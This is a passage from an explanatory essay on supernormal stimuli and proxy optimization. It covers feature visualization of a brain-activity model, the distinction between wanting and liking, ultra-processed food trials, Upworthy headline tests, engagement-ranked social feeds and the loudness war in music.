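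Evans concedes that Deep Dream images lack coherence and emotional range. He attributes this to what the networks learned, and expects that training on emotional and aesthetic labels would help. He also concedes that ImageNet's photographs were composed for human viewers, so they are closer to art than raw vision is. He thinks sensory optimization has most trouble explaining how art conveys ideas or first-hand experience, because an image built from what a network has already learned can't add information about a war that was absent from its training data.

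For reaction-based targets, the account is useful because it shows how little information an optimizer needs. A network trained only to label photographs, without any data on what people like, already provides a direction in which to exaggerate. Reward models trained on people's choices between images give an optimizer a more direct signal, and a later section examines what they exaggerate.

### An optimized image for a predicted face area

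In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied feature visualization to TRIBE v2, Meta's model for predicting the brain activity a scanner would record while someone watches a video. They kept the model fixed and searched for still images that would maximize its prediction for one brain region at a time. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

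The search started from random settings and took 3,000 steps. At each step, the computer adjusted the image to raise the predicted activity in the face area, minus the average predicted activity in the rest of the cortex. Without that subtraction, the search tended to find images that activated many regions at once. Bladon and Bent ran it five times, and facial features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines appeared every time. They compared the strongest result with other images:

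| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph. This ratio depends on the choice of baseline, because zero on this scale is an average level of activity, not an absence of it. The ratio is about 3.6 with the noise images as the baseline. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, so another portrait might have narrowed the gap.

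Every number in the table is a model's prediction. Nobody in the study viewed the images, in a scanner or otherwise. The search finds whatever raises the prediction, including patterns that exploit errors in the model. When Bladon and Bent let it use colour, the score rose slightly to 0.343, but the image gained a fine pink and teal texture that they regard as partly an exploit. The highest-scoring image was also not clearly the most face-like. If a real face area responded to the optimized image as strongly as predicted, the image would be a supernormal stimulus. If only the model's prediction rose, the result would be closer to reward hacking.

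Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network to design images for particular sites in the visual cortex of monkeys. Many of the sites responded more strongly to these images than to any of the natural images in the study. Bladon and Bent list a comparable test with human viewers as future work.

Even a strong response in a real brain would not show that people like the image. Tang and colleagues found that in most of the visual system, stronger responses were weakly correlated with less liking.

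## Wanting and liking in engineered foods

Tinbergen counted pecks, which measure how hard a gull chick works for food but not whether it enjoys anything. Studies of human eating often have the same limitation, because they measure how much people eat. People can eat more because of wanting, the drive to seek something, or liking, the pleasure it gives. People usually want what they like, so it took brain experiments to show that wanting and liking can occur separately.

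### How wanting and liking come apart

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he thought so too. To test the idea, he needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how much an animal chose to eat. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so his team put sweet solutions into rats' mouths and watched their faces.

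Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce rats' lip-licking in response to sweetness. Researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain areas involved in reward. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that these rats never voluntarily ate or drank, yet still reacted normally to sweetness. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so the reaction was not just a fixed reflex.

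Rats with so much brain damage might have stopped eating for other reasons, but experiments that raised dopamine also separated wanting from liking. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made rats intensely eager to eat without increasing their liking reactions. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), mice with a mutation that raised dopamine between their nerve cells by 70% showed the same pattern.

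Later studies found similar results in people. Blocking dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Some Parkinson's medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, sometimes to gamble or binge on food. They don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than before.

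People may not notice wanting in this sense, which differs from a considered wish. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a harmless salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often. Wanting also comes in bursts when something reminds an animal of the reward. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, injecting a stress-related chemical into rats' brains tripled their lever-pressing during a sound they associated with sugar, but did not increase it at other times.

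The most extreme case Robinson and Berridge describe involves a rod that gives mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid it after one or two touches. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, each time a rat met the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls questions how fundamental the separation between wanting and liking is. He argues that evolution had to make the same goal both worth working for and pleasant to reach, and that it would be efficient to use one mechanism for both. His argument is a reason for caution about food, because the clearest separations come from drugs, electrodes and brain damage. These cases show that wanting can rise without liking, but not that a snack can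 cause this.

### Finding the bliss point

Food companies have mostly tried to raise liking. In Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher, describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking them to rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. As the amount of sugar increased, liking rose to a peak, which he called the bliss point, and then fell. The curve is an inverted U like Berlyne's, with sweetness in place of arousal potential.

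Suppose, with invented numbers, that liking on a 100-point scale is L(s) = 80 − 0.6(s − 10)², where s is the percentage of sugar. The bliss point, where liking peaks, is 10% sugar, but the curve is so flat there that any recipe between about 8.7% and 11.3% scores within one point of the maximum. A company could therefore cut the sugar by 13% from the bliss point and lose only about one point of liking. Tests of Dr Pepper flavouring found a similar "sweet range" at the top of the curve, according to a magazine article by the journalist Michael Moss that Grandmother Africa reposted.

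Moskowitz then varied several ingredients at once and found that people fell into groups with different bliss points. If half the customers in the example prefer 6% sugar and the other half 14%, the average curve still peaks at 10%, but a drink with 10% sugar scores only 70.4 with either group. A 6% drink and a 14% drink would each score 80 with the group that prefers it. Moskowitz says this approach led to three or four kinds of Prego spaghetti sauce, and eventually to 37.

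Tasting each recipe a few times shows only people's first reaction. A company that wants people to keep eating also has to delay sensory-specific satiety, perhaps by combining contrasting flavours and textures in one product. *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States* describes certain combinations of fat, sugar and salt as overriding the mechanisms behind this kind of satiety.

### What counts as hyperpalatable

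Those combinations come from a definition that Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues published in 2019. A food is hyperpalatable if it meets both conditions in any row of this table:

| Type of food | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sugar, as in desserts | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar |
| Fat and sodium, as in meat dishes | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight |
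| Carbohydrate and sodium, as in breads | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate | At least 0.20% sodium by weight |

The definition of hyperpalatable food includes fast food and excludes raw fruit, as researchers would expect. *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* cites evidence that healthy people prefer foods that meet the definition. In *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025) analysed 314,229 items from 17 countries and found that the hyperpalatable ones exceeded the definition's thresholds by 70–229%.

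Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed foods are overlapping but distinct categories. Ultra-processed foods, such as many breakfast cereals and mass-produced breads, are industrial products that combine extracts of other foods with additives. The category comes from Nova, which classifies foods by processing rather than nutrients. In *Nutrients or processing?*, 46.8% of 2,665 items from a British diet survey were hyperpalatable, and about a fifth of those were not ultra-processed. Home-cooked food can also be hyperpalatable, such as a 100-gram portion of roast potatoes with 150 calories, 5 grams of fat and 0.8 grams of salt, which gets 30% of its calories from fat and contains about 0.31% sodium.

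*Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) objects that the concept of hyperpalatable food is circular, because researchers define these foods by nutrient combinations they have linked to overeating, then say people overeat them because they are hyperpalatable. The definition can avoid this problem if it predicts how much people eat or enjoy foods that weren't used to create it. Even then, the name would be misleading if people ate more of these foods without finding them more pleasant.

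### Testing the claim that these foods are superstimuli

Several writers have suggested that ultra-processed foods have supernormal appeal, as the red rod had for gull chicks. Whether they do depends on which response researchers measure. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, measured both how much people ate and how pleasant they found the food.

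In one trial, 20 adults lived in a hospital research unit for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Staff served about twice the calories each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals on offer matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium. On average, people ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

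People rated the ultra-processed food 4.8 points more pleasant than the unprocessed food on a 100-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the simple explanation that people overate because the food was more pleasant, although it doesn't prove that they enjoyed the diets equally. With a standard error of 3.1, the data are compatible with anything from about 2 points in favour of the unprocessed diet to 11 points in favour of the ultra-processed one. People also gave these ratings after the first bite, so the ratings wouldn't show whether one food stayed pleasant for longer during the meal.

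Other differences between the diets could explain the extra eating:

- **Energy density.** Hall and colleagues matched the diets' overall calories per gram partly by dissolving fibre in drinks. The solid food in the ultra-processed diet had about 85% more calories per gram, so people who ate the same weight of it would get far more energy without noticing.
- **Eating rate.** People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, perhaps because softer food is easier to chew. Those whose speed differed most between diets also tended to have the largest differences in intake (a correlation of 0.45).
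- **Protein.** The ultra-processed diet contained slightly less protein, and people may have eaten more of it to get their usual amount. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half the effect.

The gap also narrowed during the trial, as intake fell by about 25 calories each day on the ultra-processed diet and by only 8 on the other. If both trends had continued, intake would have been equal about three weeks later, though two weeks of data are a weak basis for that prediction. On the one day a week that people spent in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, they ate about the same on both diets. How much more people eat on an ultra-processed diet therefore seems to depend on the particular meals and setting.

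A Japanese trial also found that people ate 814 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, but it included only nine men, who knew which diet they were on. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) lists further problems with the trials. In Hall's, for example, the diets used different dishes, with ravioli on one and baked cod on the other, so they differed in more than processing.

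The UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), tested people at home for longer. It gave 55 overweight adults in England an ultraprocessed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed British healthy-eating advice, and people could eat as much as they liked. They lost weight on both, but more on the minimally processed diet (2.06% of body weight, compared with 1.05%). A superstimulus need not cause weight gain, because the response to it can be stronger than the response to natural food and still be moderate.

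Participants' overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly, but they rated the flavours and tastes of the minimally processed diet lower. All ten people who withdrew during a diet were on the minimally processed one. Yet participants' cravings for savoury food fell more on that diet, and they found it easier to resist a food they craved. The ultra-processed diet's better-rated taste may explain part of the difference in weight loss, contrary to what the ratings in Hall's trial suggest. The ultra-processed food also came in branded packaging, which may have contributed.

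Comparing ultra-processed foods with each other gives a cleaner test of eating rate. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat slowly and one with textures they eat quickly. Eating rate had a lasting effect on how many calories people ate. Hall told CSPI, an American consumer group, that his follow-up study would separate the effects of energy density, hyperpalatability and eating rate.

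The evidence that ultra-processed diets make people eat more is fairly strong, at least over weeks, but the evidence that they produce unusual pleasure is weak. They may be superstimuli for intake but not for liking.

### Optimizing intake or liking

A company may choose different recipes depending on whether it measures liking or intake. Suppose people rate a firm version of a ready meal 74 out of 100 and eat 600 calories of it, and rate a softer version 72 but eat it 20% faster. Hall and colleagues cite research in which a 20% change in eating rate changed intake by 10–13%, so people would eat 660 to 678 calories of the soft version. A company that maximizes ratings would sell the firm version, while one that maximizes intake would sell the soft one.

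The amount of a food people eat may not show how much they enjoy it. Companies that measure consumption may assume it does, because people don't usually eat much of a food they dislike, but *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* quotes a review concluding that palatability affects which foods people eat but not how much. Animal researchers have long had to deal with this problem. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that any test in which an animal chooses to eat depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure, which is why Berridge's team put the sugar directly into the rats' mouths.

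Ratings avoid some of this confusion but do not settle which reaction matters. In UPDATE, participants rated the two diets about equally overall and the ultra-processed diet higher for taste, while the minimally processed diet did better on cravings and weight loss. The notation r(x, h) treats a person's reaction as a single number, but the best x depends on whether r measures enjoyment, craving or calories. Health is another measure, and *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* (2026) notes that the greater weight loss on the minimally processed diet in UPDATE did not bring broadly better results for heart and metabolic health.

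### The dispute over food addiction

Moskowitz denies that a bliss point makes food addictive. "It just makes it delicious," he told Retro Report. By contrast, a lawsuit in San Francisco describes ultra-processed foods as hyperpalatable, meaning they can cause addictive responses through the brain's pleasure and reward pathways. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* argues that home-cooked food with the same nutrients should then be just as addictive.

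Both sides here link addiction to pleasure, but in Robinson and Berridge's theory, addiction can develop without an increase in pleasure. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive to the drug and to reminders of it, so they want it more even if they like it no more than before. If food addiction works this way, similar pleasantness ratings for two diets would not be evidence against it.

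Robinson and Berridge think that some people may develop this sensitivity without drugs. They cite brain scans showing that reminders of food can trigger unusually strong reactions in the same system in obese people who binge. Most people who eat ultra-processed food never binge, but that doesn't rule out the idea, since by Robinson and Berridge's figures only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Scans taken at one time can't show whether the food caused the sensitivity or whether people who were already sensitive became binge eaters. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, crave food constantly and show similar brain reactions because they lack it.

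The feeding trials don't show the escalation associated with addiction. In Hall's trial, people ate less of the ultra-processed diet as the days passed. But UPDATE's participants already got about 67% of their calories from ultra-processed food before the trial, and Hall and colleagues suspect that their participants ate a similar diet, so any increase in wanting could have happened years earlier.

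A ten-year study of drinkers suggests a more direct way to test whether food can be addictive. Participants who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. If people who began eating a particular food also came to want it more without liking it more, the case for food addiction would be much stronger. If wanting and liking rose and fell together, Moskowitz's view that the food is just delicious would be more plausible.

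## Clickbait and engagement feeds

A food company has to recruit tasters to find out which recipe people prefer, while a website can get a similar signal almost for free by counting clicks. But clicks, like calories eaten, don't measure how much people enjoy something.

Websites choose between headlines with A/B tests, which show each visitor a version picked at random. A difference in clicks too large to be luck must therefore come from the headlines.

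### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for testing headlines this way. Many of its headlines left out the fact readers most wanted to know, so that people would have to click to find out. This trick, known as a curiosity gap, is the classic form of clickbait.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the records of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and they tested the most promising (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023, *Negativity drives online news consumption*). Visitors to Upworthy's pages saw one version at random as a link to the story. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they thought they had enough data, and usually published the winner. They did not work out beforehand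 how many visitors a test needed, and the formula for the dashboard's "significance" score kept changing. Some headlines therefore probably won by luck, but luck matters much less when researchers analyse thousands of tests together.

Robertson and colleagues analyzed 12,448 tests that compared headlines for the same story. On average, 1.39% of showings led to a click. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly 320 extra clicks per million showings. Click rates could differ much more between whole headlines. Four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons had rates from 0.66% to 1.10%.

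Other researchers had already used the archive when a flaw was found in it. According to a post by Matias (2024) on the project's website, random assignment probably failed in 22% of the tests, from June 2013 to January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, a system that stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same version for a while, then switched to another, so the groups may have differed in when they visited. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without these tests and got nearly identical results.

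Clickbait doesn't always get the most clicks, even in these tests. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) measured how concrete the headlines were in 8,977 experiments. A more concrete headline got more clicks when the comparison headline was very vague, but fewer when the comparison was already very concrete. This looks like another inverted U, with the most clicks going to headlines that reveal something but not everything.

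### Did readers learn to ignore clickbait?

Upworthy's later stories had lower click rates than its earlier ones. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click were about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in the site's age. They take this to mean that the headlines worked best while the style was new.

That is plausible, but Upworthy didn't assign stories to dates at random, and other things changed over the same period, including Facebook, which had sent Upworthy much of its audience. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019), Facebook estimated readers' "regret" from how quickly they came back after clicking on a story. In November 2013, it began to show fewer of the stories that people soon abandoned, and Upworthy's business collapsed. The visitors who still reached the site may have been less inclined to click for reasons unrelated to boredom.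 Readers who felt cheated by a headline may also have trusted the site less, which is a kind of learning distinct from habituation.

Evidence from other publishers doesn't settle the question either. Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* reports that the gain from each headline test stayed constant over a site's first two years of testing. Chartbeat sells a headline-testing tool, so it has an interest in this result. Even if the result is right, the gain is measured against the other headlines in the same test, so it could stay constant while readers tired of curiosity gaps, as long as editors found other wording that worked.

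Clickbait has persisted. Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes a study of around 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Over that period, headlines became longer, more negative and more like clickbait at both serious and less serious outlets. Publishers may have kept using the style because it still works, or because each would lose clicks if it stopped while competitors continued.

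### Novelty effects

Online experimenters use "novelty effect" as a general term for early gains that fade. People click on a redesigned button partly because it is new, and they click less once it is familiar. The reverse also happens: the unusual app design described earlier started behind the conventional one and overtook it with use.

One formula can describe both temporary gains and temporary losses. Suppose a change has a permanent effect of +1% on clicks and a temporary effect that starts at 4% and shrinks by a fifth each day. After t days, the total effect in percent is 1 + 4 × 0.8^t if the temporary effect is a gain and 1 − 4 × 0.8^t if it is a loss.

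| Effect on clicks | First day | Average over week 1 | Average over two weeks | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty helps at first | +5.0% | +3.3% | +2.4% | +1% |
| Novelty hurts at first | −3.0% | −1.3% | −0.4% | +1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a week's test can make the same lasting improvement look three times as good as it is, or make it look harmful. Running the test for longer helps, but over several months the seasons change and the company updates other parts of the site. These changes can alter the effect of the new version by more than people's learning does, so the experimenter can't tell which changed the result.

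### How Google measured a learned reaction

Researchers on Google's search ads team found a way to separate the two, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know whether people who saw many ads, or poor ones, learned to ignore ads in general, which they call ads blindness. The basic experiment has three stages:

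1. Both groups see the normal ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees a changed system, perhaps with more ads on each page, while the other group continues to see the normal one.
3. Both groups see the normal ads again. Since the ads are now the same, any remaining difference in how often people click must come from what they saw in the second stage.

In the notation of the first section, the third stage holds the output x fixed and compares r(x, h) for two exposure histories. The researchers have to wait months for its result, so they added another group that also sees the changed ads, but they replace its members every day with people who normally see the standard ads. On any given day, this group and the long-term group see the same changed ads, but only the long-term group has had time to learn from them, so comparing the two shows the learning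 as it happens.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. People who saw better ads learned to click more often, an effect the researchers call sightedness. They could predict the direction and size of many of these shifts from the quality of the ads, but the effects of changes to the ads' visual design were much harder to predict.

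Learning of this kind can turn a short-term gain in revenue into a loss. Ad revenue is roughly the number of visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click. If a site shows 20% more ads per visit and nothing else changes, revenue rises by 20%. If people then click on 10% fewer of the ads they see and visit 10% less often, revenue is 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.972 of its original level, a loss of about 3%. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years because of its long-term studies. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though that is the company's own account. In 2011, Google also changed the formula that ranks ads to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking.

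The same design could test whether readers tire of clickbait. A publisher would show curiosity-gap headlines to one group for three months and plain ones to another, then show both groups the same headlines. The Upworthy archive can't replace this experiment because it has no records of individual readers.

### How feeds rank posts

A headline test picks one version for everybody, while a social media feed chooses posts for each person by predicting what that person will do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

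A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply the probability of each action by a weight and add the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photograph with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A provocative opinion with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry.

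### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt a defense that a platform could give for this kind of ranking, that people's behavior reveals what they want. They imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

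Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Each post has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, the deliberate self gets an average value v from each post, and its interest survives each post with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the deliberate self has had enough, posts are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The expected session length T and the deliberate self's expected net benefit S are then

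T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the deliberate self wanted to see, and the second covers those it sat through afterwards. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| p | Posts seen per session | Net benefit to the user |
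|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | User stays away |

If a platform made its posts more tempting, sessions would lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quit. The platform could not detect the problem from session length, because sessions of 14 posts could mean that more tempting posts had raised p to 0.8, leaving the user a benefit of 1, or that p was 0 and better posts had raised q to about 0.93, giving a benefit of 7.

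Tempting posts may also be more valuable, so they are not always bad for users. If v in this example rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the user does best when p is about 0.68 and sessions average 12 posts. Up to that point, users are better off with longer sessions. A platform that maximized session length would raise p to about 0.93, where sessions average 24 posts and the user's benefit has fallen to zero.

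Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is as much a philosophical choice as a psychological one. Someone who spends an evening watching silly videos may be glad of it, even if they had planned to do something else. The impulsive self resembles wanting without liking, although the model doesn't depend on any particular brain mechanism. The model also keeps p constant however much the user has seen, unlike the recommenders covered later that allow for satiation.

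In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) got a similar result by simulation. A simple agent moved around a grid looking for squares that met its needs, such as safety and belonging, and always preferred the most attractive square. When an optimizer adjusted the squares to keep the agent engaged, it produced many that were very attractive but met the need for belonging slowly. At first the agent met more of its needs, then far fewer. Unlike Google's users, who learned to ignore bad ads, the agent could not learn to avoid these squares, so the simulation probably overstates how long such a trap would hold people.

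### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied the gap between engagement and preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The researchers used it to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

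Readers rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side. But readers felt a little happier as well as angrier, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong feelings of every kind.

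A third timeline consisted of the ten tweets each person had rated best out of the twenty or so. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer feed that agrees with them more.

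The differences are fairly small, and the audit has limits. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They rated about twenty tweets one by one, which isn't how people read a feed, and they did so only once, so the ratings are weak evidence about lasting reactions. The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

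### The platforms' reply and satisfaction surveys

Platforms can reply that in Twitter's own randomized tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one, and that users who disliked the ranking could switch it off. A feed that annoys people also doesn't necessarily change their politics. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides after up to three months.

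If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, time spent is weak evidence of satisfaction, because tempting posts can lengthen sessions as much as good ones. Return visits are better evidence, because in their model people decide deliberately whether to come back. Some researchers have built recommenders that learn from when people return.

Platforms also ask people directly what they think of the content. YouTube explained in 2021 that it surveys some viewers about videos they have watched and counts the watch time as valuable only if they give four or five stars. It then trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings, which does the same job as a reward model. Such surveys cover few people compared with click data, and those who answer may not be typical. Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe users' stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

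### Legal action over addictive design

Courts and regulators have started to ask whether the design of these products is itself harmful. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Thousands of similar claims by families, school districts and states were pending in American courts, and the verdict does not decide them.

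In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission opened proceedings that covered addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024. TikTok also agreed in 2024 to withdraw an EU programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the law. TikTok rejected this finding and can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

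Autoplay and endless scrolling remove the pauses in which the deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could decide to stop. They argue that the effect of these features depends on the content, just as the effect of refilling a bowl depends on whether it holds chips or salad. A rule against autoplay would therefore help someone stuck watching clips they don't value, but would only inconvenience someone watching a series of lectures.

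## The loudness war in recorded music

A song on the radio, like a headline among other headlines, has to stand out from the songs played before and after it. Making the recording louder is an easy way to do this. For decades, record labels competed to release the loudest recordings, a contest that critics called the loudness war.

### How to make a recording louder

Digital audio stores sound as numbers with a maximum possible value. Engineers call this maximum 0 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale), so quieter levels are negative. Once a song's loudest drum hit reaches 0, turning up the whole recording would cut off the tops of its waves and distort the sound. Beyond that point, the track can only get louder if the gap between its peaks and everything else shrinks.

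Dynamic range compression, which is unrelated to the compression that makes MP3 files smaller, does this. A compressor leaves sound below a chosen threshold alone and reduces the excess above it by a fixed ratio. Suppose the threshold is −12 dB and the ratio is 4:1, so that every 4 dB above the threshold becomes 1 dB. A drum hit at 0 dB is 12 dB above the threshold, so the compressor lowers it to 3 dB above, or −9 dB. The engineer can then raise the whole track by 9 dB. The drum hit returns to 0 dB, but a sung passage that was at −18 dB is now at −9 dB. As a rough rule, an increase of 10 dB sounds twice as loud, so the singing sounds nearly twice as loud at the same volume setting.

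A limiter is a compressor with a very high ratio, and a "brickwall" limiter lets practically nothing past the threshold. The standard measure of a track's compression is the crest factor, the gap between its peak and average levels. A lower crest factor usually means a louder, more compressed track.

### Why the louder version tends to win

When people hear two versions of a recording back to back, the slightly louder one tends to sound better. One reason is that human ears are less sensitive to deep bass and high treble at low volumes, so a small increase in volume makes music seem fuller. Researchers comparing sound quality therefore have to match the loudness first.

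*Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017) describes an experiment by Croghan, Arehart and Kates that shows listeners' bias toward louder music and its limits. Twenty-three people compared versions of a rock excerpt and a classical excerpt at six levels of compression, from none to heavy. When the researchers let compression make the music louder, people preferred light compression to none. People liked heavily compressed versions less, whether or not the researchers matched the loudness.

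The advantage of being loud also applies mostly to a listener's first reaction. Someone who finds a song too loud can turn it down, which removes the extra loudness, but the compression remains every time they play it.

### From jukeboxes to compact discs

Competition over loudness is older than digital audio. In the 1940s, jukebox owners often set the volume once, so a louder record stood out from the rest. From the 1950s, producers asked for louder singles to impress the radio programme directors who chose which songs to broadcast. Later, artists whose song sounded quieter than others on a compilation album would insist on a new master.

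Vinyl physically limited loudness because a groove cut too loud could make the needle skip. This happened with some early copies of *Led Zeppelin II*, and the label recalled the album. Compact discs removed that problem in the 1980s, and in 1994 a company began mass-producing a digital limiter that could detect peaks in advance and reduce them. Rock songs of the 1980s averaged about −16.8 dBFS, while many tracks on Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?* (1995) averaged about −8 dBFS.

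Emmanuel Deruty, a music researcher, analyzed 4,500 successful or well-reviewed tracks from 1969 to 2010 for Sound on Sound's *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War*. He adjusted each track so that its highest peak was at 0 dBFS, then calculated its average level. Levels rose steadily from 1982 to 2005, and recent records were about 5 dB louder than those of the 1970s, or about 40% louder to the ear by the 10 dB rule. The crest factor rose until 1980, probably because studio equipment improved, stayed fairly level for a decade, then dropped sharply between 1990 and 2010.

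In *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, Deruty and Pachet (2015) extended the collection to 7,200 tracks released between 1967 and 2014. They estimated that engineers had applied more than 3 dB of limiting to 65% of the tracks released after 1994. Loudness peaked in 2007 and then began to fall.

The year of release predicted a track's level better than its genre did. Converted to standard deviations, the spread in average level was about 3.0 dB among tracks from the same year and 3.8 dB among tracks of the same genre. Competition between each song and whatever else was on sale could explain this, but so could every genre getting the same new limiters at the same time.

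### What happened to the dynamics

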